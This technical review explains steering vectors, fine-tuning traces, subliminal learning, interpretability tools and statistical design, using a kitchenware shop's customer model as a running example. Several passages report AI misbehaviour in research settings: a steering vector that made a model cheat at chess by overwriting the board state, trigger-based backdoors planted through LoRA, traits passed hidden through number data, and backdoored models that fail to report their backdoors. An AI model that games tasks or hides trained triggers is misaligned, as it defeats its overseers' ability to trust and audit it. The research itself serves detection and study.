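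The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the differences between the two models' middle-layer activations. They then multiplied these averages by a strength factor and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about "cozy cat coffee", and a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks. The team also used Patchscope, a technique that inserts a vector into a prompt about repeating words and records which words the model then predicts. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training subject.

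To avoid relying on their own reading of such outputs, Minder and colleagues gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out each model's training objective. GPT-5 could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified at least the broad objective for 91% of the models. Without the activation differences, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. It recovered finer details less often, earning one of the top two grades for 30% of the models with the activation differences and 1% without them.

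These steering tests added the difference to the fine-tuned model, whose weights already contained the change. They show that the difference carries information about the training, but not that it would turn the original model into the fine-tuned one. A separate experiment measured how much the fine-tuned model depends on it. If $P$ is the projection onto the average difference, the team replaced each activation with

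$$\tilde{h} = P\,h_{\text{original}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{tuned}},$$

which undoes the fine-tune along that one direction and keeps the rest. For example, if the original activation is (0.5, 0.5), the fine-tuned one is (1.1, 0.6) and the average difference points along (1, 0), the result is (0.5, 0.6).

This made three small fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training documents. Two of them also got better at predicting unrelated text. The third got slightly worse on unrelated text, but about as much as when the team replaced other directions. Minder and colleagues conclude that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. Every document in a narrow training set has the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by favouring that subject all the time, and the training data includes no unrelated text on which doing so would raise the loss.

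Adding unrelated text to the training data introduces that penalty. The team kept 40,000 training documents and mixed in web text. One web text for every ten documents already weakened the traces substantially, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. The models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces disappeared fastest.

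These traces are stronger when the training set is narrower. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the broad training that turns a base model into a chat model, and weaker traces after more realistic training on a specialist field. They warn that researchers who test their tools on narrowly fine-tuned models may be studying an artificially easy case. A shop that trains a model only on complaints would be close to that case. The model's activations might shift towards formality from the first tokens of any text, though the shift may be too small to change its replies.

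### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that does not express it. In a typical experiment, a system prompt tells the teacher to love cats, and the teacher writes lists of numbers. Researchers discard any output that contains more than numbers and fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before fine-tuning.

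Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this with two vectors. The teacher's vector is the average change that the cat prompt makes to the model's activations, and the student's vector is the average change that fine-tuning makes to its activations. The cosine similarity between the two rose during training, but it stayed at about 0.1 for a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary prompt.

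When the team removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait, even though the teacher still had the cat prompt. When they removed the prompt and steered the teacher with the vector instead, the student acquired the trait. After training, they replaced the student's activation along its own vector with the original model's, which removed more than half of the trait.

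A steering vector for loving cats makes the model talk about cats, but it also changes the probabilities of digits in arbitrary ways. A student can learn to match those digits by learning the same vector, which then also affects its answers about animals. Another model represents cats and digits differently, so the same numbers generally don't transmit the trait to it. Blank and colleagues also found that steering predicts which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn the preferences that a vector could induce in the original model, and they did not learn the four that steering could not induce. Students even learned random steering vectors, which had no recognisable trait.

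If the shop has a copy of the same model write the formal replies under a long system prompt, training on those replies may also teach the new model other parts of the prompt, including instructions that had no visible effect on the replies.

Adding the student's vector to the original Qwen model did not fully reproduce the student's preference for cats, so a single vector is not a full explanation here either. Full fine-tuning did not produce the trait in any of the three models tested, and LoRA produced it only with an optimiser that rescales each weight's step, such as Adam.

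In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) also found no effect with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. In one experiment, 8.9% of answers mentioned wolves before training, compared with 50.4% after training at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. However, Chen and colleagues (discussed below) cite a post in which Lawrence Feng claims that the effect occurs at every rank with a suitable learning rate and enough data.

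Nief and colleagues also found that the learned preference depends on the system prompt. With a rank-8 LoRA, a student trained under a prompt naming it as ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under a prompt naming it as Qwen. They also switched the LoRA on and off at individual tokens. For students trained under the Qwen prompt, switching the LoRA on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, and switching it off only at that word removed most of the effect. At ranks below 64, the strongest rank-one part of the update was enough to produce most of the effect.

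That rank-one part has the form $b\,(a \cdot h)$, where $a \cdot h$ is large at "Qwen". It adds one direction, $b$, as Blank and colleagues found, but only where that familiar word appears. The two accounts are compatible because the student's vector looks constant when every prompt contains it.

The shop's system prompt comes before every message, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the system prompt's tokens are the same whatever the customer writes. If the shop trains only on complaints, an update that changes the activations at those tokens can fit the data, and the same change would also be present when a customer asks for a recipe.

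### Why the transfer needs so much data

Subliminal learning usually takes thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked whether small datasets contain too little information about the trait or too much noise. Their teacher was a model with a known steering vector $d_T$, and their student could learn only a vector $d_S$, so they could compare the two vectors directly. They trained one version of the student on the digits the teacher wrote and another on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

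For a small $d_T$, the first training step moves the student towards $G d_T$ instead of $d_T$. The matrix $G$, known as the Fisher matrix, measures how strongly each direction affects the predicted digits. Directions with little effect on the digits are underrepresented in the first step, but further steps correct this. Along a direction where $G$ has strength $\lambda$, the fraction of $d_T$ recovered after $k$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ is

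$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k.$$

At a learning rate of 0.5, the student recovers 50% of the teacher's vector along a strong direction ($\lambda = 1$) after one step, and 0.5% along a weak one ($\lambda = 0.01$). After 100 steps, it has recovered 100% along the strong direction and 39% along the weak one, which reaches 99% after 1,000 steps.

Training on written digits adds noise, because each digit is one draw from the teacher's probabilities. As training continues, the standard deviation of the resulting error approaches $1/\sqrt{N\lambda}$ for $N$ training tokens. With 1,000 tokens, this limit is 0.03 along the strong direction and 0.32 along the weak one. Reducing it to 0.03 along the weak direction takes 100,000 tokens. Recovering the weak directions requires long training, which also amplifies their noise.

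The experiments fit this account. With full probabilities, 500 number sequences were enough for Qwen2.5-7B to recover 99% of the vector along the strongest group of directions and 77% along the weakest. With written digits from 500 sequences, the error was lowest after 100 updates and then grew, while with 8,000 sequences it was lowest after 880 updates. New completions of the same 500 prompts helped as much as new prompts.

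Chen and colleagues studied small vectors, and their student could change only through them, so a LoRA may behave differently. Still, their result may explain why fresh examples helped more than repeated passes in the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues. Each formal reply in the shop's file is also one of many that would have worked. Training on several replies to the same complaint might help the model learn what they have in common, whereas another pass over the same reply repeats its incidental wording.

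### Reuse of existing neurons

Vectors can only induce a love of cats because the model already has some representation of cats. Work on individual neurons gives a more detailed picture of this reuse. The last matrix of a feed-forward network has one column $w_j$ for each neuron, and the network's output is

$$W_d\,m = \sum_j m_j\,w_j.$$

Each neuron adds a fixed vector $w_j$ at a strength $m_j$ that depends on the text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". They compared neurons in the original models with the same neurons after fine-tuning had introduced backdoors, subliminal preferences and broad misbehaviour learned from narrow training. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the model's first, large-scale training. In tests,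 steering with the vectors of selected neurons worked about as well as trained steering methods.

Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), addresses the objection that a neuron responds to too many unrelated things to have one function. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

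Suppose a neuron in the shop's model already adds a vector $w_j$ that favours formal wording, at a strength of 0.2 on complaints. Fine-tuning could raise that strength to 0.9 by changing the weights that feed into the neuron, without changing $w_j$. This would have the same effect on complaints as steering with $0.7\,w_j$, but the effect on recipe requests would depend on how the neuron responds to them with its new input weights. Wang and colleagues explain their own results similarly, proposing that LoRA and trained vectors both push activations towards representations that the original model already uses.

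### Skills that one vector does not capture

Reuse is a less obvious explanation when the model has to learn something new. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) generated a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. No pretraining text could have contained this function. They fine-tuned a teacher model on 50,000 examples of the function's inputs and outputs, then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and ordinary answers, after filtering out digits and anything related to the task. They also trained a single steering vector directly on the task. They repeated the comparison on a second task, counting letters in a list of words, which the original model got right 27.3% of the time. Scores for the random network are $R^2$, the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the model's answers explain.

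| Task | Steering vector | Student model |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, familiar range of inputs | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Random network, unfamiliar inputs | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Letter counting, familiar range of counts | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Letter counting, counts outside that range | 0% | 11.1% |

The vector and the student looked equivalent on familiar inputs to the random network. On unfamiliar inputs, the vector did worse than a simple linear formula, which scored 0.27 on the ordinary test. The teacher scored 0.92 and the student fell far short of it, so the vector's 0.39 is well below what fine-tuning on the task can achieve. Testing a vector only on prompts like its training data would overestimate how well it replaces a fine-tune.

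A single steering vector can produce complicated behaviour. In the same study, one made a model try to cheat in every game against a chess engine, for example by overwriting the state of the board. The model could presumably already edit files, so the vector only had to make it more likely to do so.

Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on number sequences the teacher generated answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names or no name. It still answered most prompts with women's names in English, so it had learned the condition only partially. In a second version, they steered the teacher instead of fine-tuning it, so the vector Wang and colleagues trained is probably not the only one that can produce a cue-dependent behaviour.

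Formality should be more like cheating at chess than like computing a random function, because a language model can already write formally. The random-network experiment supports this. When the student trained on the teacher's written words instead of its probabilities, it learned nothing of the function ($R^2$ of 0.00). Yet all its answers had the right format, four whole numbers separated by commas, compared with 0.1% of the original model's answers. Formality may pass to a student as easily as format did.

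It is harder for the shop to make the change depend on the message. To check whether it does, the shop can average the activation differences separately over complaints and over other messages, using texts that were not in the training data. If the two averages are nearly equal, one vector may describe the fine-tune well, but the model has probably learned to be formal whether or not the message is a complaint.

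## Describing the change in words

After the kitchenware shop fine-tunes or steers its model, it has to record what changed. It could make any of the four statements below, which differ in how far they go beyond the data it has collected.

| Kind of description | The shop's statement | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of a behaviour | "The model answers 92% of complaints formally." | A clearly different rate on new complaints |
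| Change in probabilities | "Formal replies to complaints have become more probable." | Formal replies outside the training file that became less probable |
| Movement along a direction | "On complaints, activations have moved along the formality direction, which makes the replies formal." | Replies that stay formal without the movement |
| Trait | "The model has become formal." | Replies as breezy as before in other situations |

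Suppose a judge model labels the replies to 184 out of 200 complaints as formal. The rate in this sample is 92%, and given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 88% and 96%. This estimate applies to further complaints of the same kind. If nearly all 200 were about late parcels, it is a poor guide to the rate for complaints about cracked lids.

To describe a change in probabilities, the shop takes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and compares the changed model $q$ with the original model $p$:

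$$\Delta(x, y) = \log q(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

Measuring the change in probability can reveal changes too small to see in a sample, such as a rise in the probability of "Dear" from 0.01 to 0.02. But a large change may also have no visible effect. A long formal reply whose probability rises from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-30}$ gains 23 nats but is still too improbable for any customer to receive. Saying that formal replies in general have become more probable also makes a prediction about formal replies that the shop never wrote. That prediction can fail, as shown by Ren's rephrased responses, which gained probability early in training and then lost it.

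A movement along a direction is simple to measure: the shop projects the activation difference onto a vector $d$ of length 1. The claim that this movement makes the replies formal needs an experiment. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives two conditions for a direction that controls a behaviour: adding it should bring the behaviour out, and removing the activation's component along it should suppress the behaviour. The removal is

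$$h' = h - (d \cdot h)\,d.$$

In the two-number example, with $d = (1, 0)$, this changes an activation of (1.1, 1) to (0, 1). The original model had a formality of 0.5 on complaints, so the edited activation is less formal than the original, and an informal reply would prove little. A fairer test is to restore the original model's component, as Minder and colleagues did with their fine-tuned models. In this example, that gives (0.5, 1).

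Describing the change as a trait goes furthest beyond the data. "The model has become formal" implies that its poems, jokes and answers about descaling will also be formal. If the shop's training works as intended, that statement is false. "The model is formal with people who complain" describes a narrower trait, but it still implies formal replies to complaints in French or about a hotel room, which the shop has probably never tested.

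### Reading the top tokens

A direction called "formality" is a list of thousands of numbers. The simplest way to find a possible name for a direction is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as the model does with its final activation, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on hidden functions and risky choices. They applied this tool to a vector extracted from a model that had learned to choose safe options. The top ten tokens at layer 22 included "cautious", "lowering", and Chinese, Kannada and Russian words for reduction. They also included "clarinet", which scored about as high as "cautious".

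To check the tool, the team counted how many of the top ten tokens at ten layers were related to risk or safety. Many layers gave recognisable lists, although vectors trained from scratch gave less recognisable ones. The vectors for hidden functions and cities had no evident meaning. The check is weak because the people counting knew what the model had learned, and someone who expects caution is likely to accept "lowering" as a match. The tool may also work poorly for formality if formality raises the probability of many words slightly instead of a few words a lot.

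### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Anthropic, which developed the method, explains that nobody can check the description directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. Comparing the reconstruction with the original activation provides an indirect check.

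If $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The team first trained both copies on summaries of the text before each activation, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate reconstruction then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

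The two copies could have reached a high score by using a private code that means nothing to a human reader. To test for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model has read, and further training did not make these claims less common. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true.

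They also tested whether the descriptions identify something that affects the output. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned rabbits. They changed the rabbits in the description to mice, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering succeeded only about half the time. The steering may also simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

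A second experiment avoids that problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model uses, because the edit didn't insert any odd numbers.

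Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs can name the concept a steering vector represents. They added vectors for 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. An NLA trained on layer 24 named the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 activations than from layer 24 activations. A short final stage of training, in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, made the descriptions more accurate but less likely to mention the added concept. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague.

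The shop would also want to know whether a reply would have been breezy if the customer had not complained. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and other activation-based tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The shop can test this more directly by running the model on the message with and without the complaint.

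### Text that activates a direction

Another approach is to find examples of a direction instead of a description. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write such examples. They call it a MAEM, short for maximally-activating example metamodel. It receives a direction $d$ and writes a text $x$, and its reward is the highest cosine similarity between $d$ and the original model's activation at any token $t$:

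$$s(d, x) = \max_t \cos\big(d, h_t(x)\big)$$

Anyone with the original model can check this score by running the model on the text. For a formality vector, the MAEM might write the opening of a solicitor's letter.

The team tested several tools on steering vectors for known concepts. A judge model read eight texts from each tool and chose the concept from ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for difference-in-means vectors and for vectors trained on preferences between statements.

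| Source of the texts | Difference in means (334 concepts) | Trained vectors (119 behaviours) |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8 | 83.7 |
| NLA | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| Top tokens, from a newer method called the J-lens | 85.3 | 71.4 |
| Search of 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| The steered model's own output | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| New texts labelled with the concept | 99.4 | 99.2 |

The MAEM and the NLA did about equally well, and both beat the token list and the search. This is good evidence that a steering vector contains readable information about its concept. But the judge chose from ten candidates, which is easier than naming a concept unaided. It might pick "formality" over nine unrelated concepts for a vector that represents legal language.

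De Schamphelaere and colleagues also read rank-one LoRA updates, which have the form $b\,(a \cdot h)$. They trained 48 of them as backdoors, each of which makes a model produce certain words after a trigger. For the 32 triggers that were themes, such as Norway or dogs, 85% of the texts that the MAEM wrote for $b$ contained one of the backdoor's words. For $a$, 69% of the texts named the trigger, after the team chose the better of $a$ and $-a$. None of the texts for $a$ named the trigger when it was a three-digit code. If the shop trained a rank-one update, it could read $b$ for signs of formality and $a$ for signs of complaints. The result for three-digit codes suggests that the shop might find a broad subject in $a$ but miss a narrow cue.

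The cosine confirms that a text activates the direction, but a reader still has to decide what the texts have in common, and MAEM texts tend to resemble one another. The team used MAEM texts to describe features, which are directions that a separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, finds in a model's activations. Descriptions based on MAEM texts matched only 38% of the other passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on web text. For 11% of features, eight attempts typically produced no text that activated the feature. This failure rate was 29% for features related to lists and tables and 0.1% for topics, so directions for formatting may be harder to interpret than directions for subject matter.

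A direction's effect on the output can also differ from what activates it. Shone and Dunlap point out that an automated description of when their "John" neuron activates does not mention John. The shop should therefore also steer with the vector and read the replies.

### What fine-tuned models report about themselves

The shop could also ask the model how it has changed. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking when asked how they tend to choose between two lotteries.

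*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated this experiment and two others by Betley's team on open-weight models. With a rank-one LoRA in a single layer, the models reported the trained behaviour in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about writing insecure code. Models trained to play a game in which they try to make the user say a secret word reported this in 66% of answers for one word and 56% for another. A single trained steering vector did as well or slightly better on all of these.

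These results show that training a model on a behaviour can change its answers about that behaviour, but not that the model has observed its own behaviour. One question, which required a one-word answer, was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A vector that favours risk in every context would change both the model's choices and its answer to this question. The self-reports were also specific to each behaviour. Vectors for risk and for insecure code had cosine similarities near zero in most comparisons, and using one in place of the other produced the relevant self-report in only 10% to 22% of answers.

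*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets Betley's result more strongly, as requiring a model to have privileged access to its own internals. It also describes a result from Plunkett and colleagues that is hard to explain by a general preference for one word. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for each attribute of the options. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing their own choices.

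A model's description of its own behaviour, even if accurate, may come from a different part of the model than the behaviour itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open-weight models while they filled in questionnaires and while they performed risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions controlled the questionnaire answers and the behaviour in the tasks. A steering vector that makes a model call itself formal might therefore barely change its replies to complaints.

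Self-reports seem least reliable for the kind of change the shop wants, where the behaviour depends on a trigger. Wang and colleagues' backdoored models failed to report their backdoors and did worse on those questions than the original model. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) likewise notes that self-awareness weakens for such behaviours. If the model says it answers formally only when customers complain, the shop still has to check its replies to recipe requests.

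### The case against naming directions

Naming a direction usually means assuming that more of the direction gives more of the same concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. If $d$ represents formality, then $2d$ should make a reply more formal, and adding a vector for French to $d$ should produce formal French. Hewitt's four-task vector contradicts the first assumption, and the pair of vectors whose sum steered towards an unrelated task contradicts the second.

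A few units in later layers would be enough to break the first assumption. Suppose a vector has strength $\alpha$, and later layers compute

$$f(\alpha) = \max(0, \alpha) - 2\max(0, \alpha - 1) + \max(0, \alpha - 2).$$

This is 1 when $\alpha = 1$ and 0 when $\alpha$ is 0, 2 or more. If $f$ controls formality, the vector makes replies formal at a strength of 1 and has no effect on formality at 2. Similar units shifted by 1 would respond at a strength of 2 and could control something else, such as negative sentiment, so the name "formality" would be right only at a strength of 1.

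One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, because gradient descent searched for exactly this behaviour. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, that trained vectors steer better than averages, and that anyone who relies on a distinction between natural and artificial vectors should define it. We don't yet know how common such vectors are, but Shone and Dunlap found that the vectors neurons add keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that many directions in a model are well behaved.

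Vectors for the same task can differ, which also makes them hard to name. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with code names, the obvious vector for a code name that stands for London is the model's average activation on "London" minus its activation on the code name. This vector worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors for such tasks had very low cosine similarity to the obvious ones. The trained vectors also differed from run to run.

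All these vectors might still share a small part that does the work. Suppose only the first of three numbers affects the output. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) then have the same effect, but their cosine similarity is only 0.1:

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 3 \times 0 + 0 \times 3}{\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{10}} = 0.1$$

Searching for text with a high cosine similarity to the first vector would mostly find text that matches the 3, which has no effect on the output. This could help explain why the MAEM identified trained vectors less often than it did differences in means, although the two sets also covered different concepts.

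### Directions as detectors

If a direction represents a concept, an activation's position along it should show whether the text contains the concept. Hsu and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks. They projected each prompt's last activation onto one direction, then trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from that number. They compared the directions that LoRA and ReFT had learned with random directions and with directions from a probe trained on labelled prompts. The table shows their results averaged over four models. Half of the prompts contained the concept, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

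| Direction | Accuracy averaged over all layers | Accuracy at each task's best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on labelled prompts | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| LoRA | 71.7% | 93.8% |
| ReFT | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| Random | 66.8% | 91.1% |

The LoRA and ReFT directions steered the models effectively but detected their concepts only a little better than random directions did. At the best layer, they scored much closer to the probe, but even a random direction was right 91% of the time there. A high score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents a concept.

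The comparison favours the probe, which was trained for this task on up to 200 labelled prompts, while LoRA and ReFT were trained on 10 examples to produce a behaviour. The test also used the direction that each method adds to the output, and a direction that makes the output more formal need not be useful for identifying complaints. In a rank-one LoRA, the added direction is $b$, while $a$ determines when the update acts.

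Still, the probe's directions are evidence against the claim that no direction should be named. They detected their concepts in nearly every test, and at a fixed strength they also steered three of the four models to average scores of 65% to 74%. Shone and Dunlap found a similar difference between detection and steering in individual neurons, which steered about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Successful steering alone therefore does not justify naming a direction. A name is better justified when the direction comes from labelled examples, because the labels define what it should detect and its detection can be tested on new examples.

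### Which descriptions the evidence supports

The shop can state a rate once it has a sample of complaints and a standard for judging the replies. After scoring particular replies under both models, it can say whether they have become more probable. To extend that claim to formal replies in general, it also needs to score formal replies that were not in the training file.

If adding the direction makes the original model formal and undoing the movement makes the changed model breezy again, the shop can say that the direction controls formality at the layer, strengths and prompts it tested. A vector from matched replies is the difference between the shop's formal and breezy replies, but calling it "formality" is a hypothesis that the shop can test on other kinds of labelled text, such as letters and news reports. A direction extracted from a LoRA has no labels behind it, so a name that comes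 from an NLA or a MAEM needs this test even more.

Neither these tools nor the model's own report is enough to show that "the model has become formal". That claim would need rates from many situations besides complaints, and if the training has worked, the replies to questions about descaling will be evidence against the claim.

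## Measuring the shift on targeted prompts

To show that its model has become formal with customers who complain, and not with everyone, the kitchenware shop has to measure four rates: how often the original model and the changed model each reply formally to complaints and to other messages.

### The two-by-two design

The shop collects complaints and other messages that it did not use to train the model, build the steering vector or choose the steering strength. Both models then answer every message, preferably several times, because a model's answers to the same message can vary. Suppose there are 200 complaints and 200 other messages, with the following results.

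| Share of formal replies | Original model | Changed model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 20% | 80% | +60 points |
| Other messages | 20% | 35% | +15 points |

The targeted excess is the change on complaints minus the change on other messages:

$$E = (q_T - p_T) - (q_U - p_U) = 60 - 15 = 45 \text{ points}$$

Here $p$ is the original model's rate, $q$ is the changed model's rate, $T$ stands for complaints and $U$ for other messages. The shop should report the change on each type of message along with the excess, because a rise of 75 points on complaints and 30 points on other messages would also give an excess of 45 points.

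*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) distinguishes specificity from "efficacy", which is whether an intervention changes the target property. The table covers only part of specificity, since replies to complaints could also have become vaguer or less accurate. The result also depends on which other messages the shop picks.

The excess is easiest to interpret when both classes start at the same rate. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of a formal reply by 16. If the original model had answered only 1% of other messages formally, the same 16-fold increase in odds would have raised that rate to 14%. The excess would then be 47 points, although the intervention had the same effect on the odds in both classes. If the starting rates differ, the shop should also compare the changes in odds.

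Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used three separate sets of examples: one to build steering vectors for seven behaviours, a second to choose the layer and strength, and a third to test the final choice, which he did not revise afterwards. Some settings steered towards a behaviour and others away from it. Across all 109 settings, on four models, the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour moved in the intended direction by an average of 0.125 in the second set and 0.124 in the third, so choosing the best setting had barely inflated the measured gains.

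### Controls

The shop should also run the original model with a system prompt that asks for formal replies to complaints. If this produces the same excess, training or steering has added little.

For steering, the usual second control is a random vector of the same length, which shows whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. This control may be too weak, because vectors of the same length can change the model's output by different amounts. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) measured the KL divergence between steered and unsteered next-token probabilities at five strengths, and found that random vectors produced only 54% to 60% as much divergence as the real vector of the same length.

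Raj therefore added a stricter control, using random vectors scaled until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. In another control, he swapped the two answers in each contrast pair with 50% probability before computing the vector. The real vectors' average gain was 0.124, and the gains in all the controls were close to zero, so the gain depends on the learned direction and not just on the size of the disturbance.

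The control for fine-tuning is a second model trained on the same complaints with breezy replies. Kaplan (2026) used the same design in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, comparing models trained on harmful medical advice with one trained on correct answers to the same questions.

### Uncertainty from prompts and replies

If each model answers each prompt once and all the results are independent, the variances of the four rates add up. The standard error of the excess is

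$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.35 \times 0.65}{200}} \approx 0.059.$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±12 points, or 33 to 57.

The results are not really independent, because both models answer the same prompts. A customer who writes like a solicitor may get a formal reply from either model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting the two models' scores on each prompt and computing the standard error from those differences. For $n$ prompts, the variance of the average difference is

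$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s_q) + \operatorname{Var}(s_p) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(s_q, s_p)}{n}$$

where $s_p$ and $s_q$ are the two models' scores on a prompt. The covariance is positive when the models tend to agree on which prompts call for formality, so pairing reduces the error.

Suppose 122 replies to complaints change from breezy to formal and 2 change from formal to breezy, while among replies to other messages, 36 become formal and 6 become breezy. The rates are the same as before, but the interval for the excess shrinks from ±12 points to ±9.

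Sampling several replies per prompt reduces the error further by averaging out the randomness in the replies, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from which prompts the shop happened to collect. In Miller's example, with questions spread evenly from very hard to very easy, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds.

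The shop should average the replies to each prompt before computing the error. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the error. In the extreme case where a model always answers a given prompt in the same register, five replies to each of 200 complaints contain no more information than one reply to each. Counting them as 1,000 results would shrink the interval around 80% from ±5.5 points to ±2.5. The shop should also average the replies to paraphrases of the same complaint.

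Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to remove the randomness, because this changes the behaviour under study. Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. A model that replies formally to a complaint 60% of the time would do so every time at temperature zero.

Kaplan recommends two checks on precision. The first is a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. In his tests of whether models seek more resources than they need, two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The second check is to calculate the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For other messages in the paired example, that is about 9 points. If the shop had found no leakage with this design, it could easily have missed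 5 points of leakage. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many prompts.

### Uncertainty from training

All these intervals describe one trained model. If the shop trained again on the same data, it would get slightly different weights and perhaps a different excess.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial LoRA weights and the order of the examples. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This variation was about twice the sampling error and larger than any effect of data or training method they had been trying to explain. They estimated that confirming a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 training runs per method.

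The trained style was much steadier across the three runs, with the median reasoning text entirely in Greek in each. This is encouraging for developers who want to change a model's register, although a measure at its maximum cannot show much variation.

Fixing the seed does not remove the variation between training runs. In *AQLoRA* (2026), three runs with the same seed varied as much as six with different seeds, because some of the graphics processor's calculations were not exactly repeatable. The shop should therefore train several models and report the excess for each. A difference-in-means vector has no training seed, but the shop can rebuild it from different random halves of the contrast pairs to see how much the result depends on which pairs are used.

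### Instruments for measuring style

The shop also has to decide what counts as a formal reply. It has five main options.

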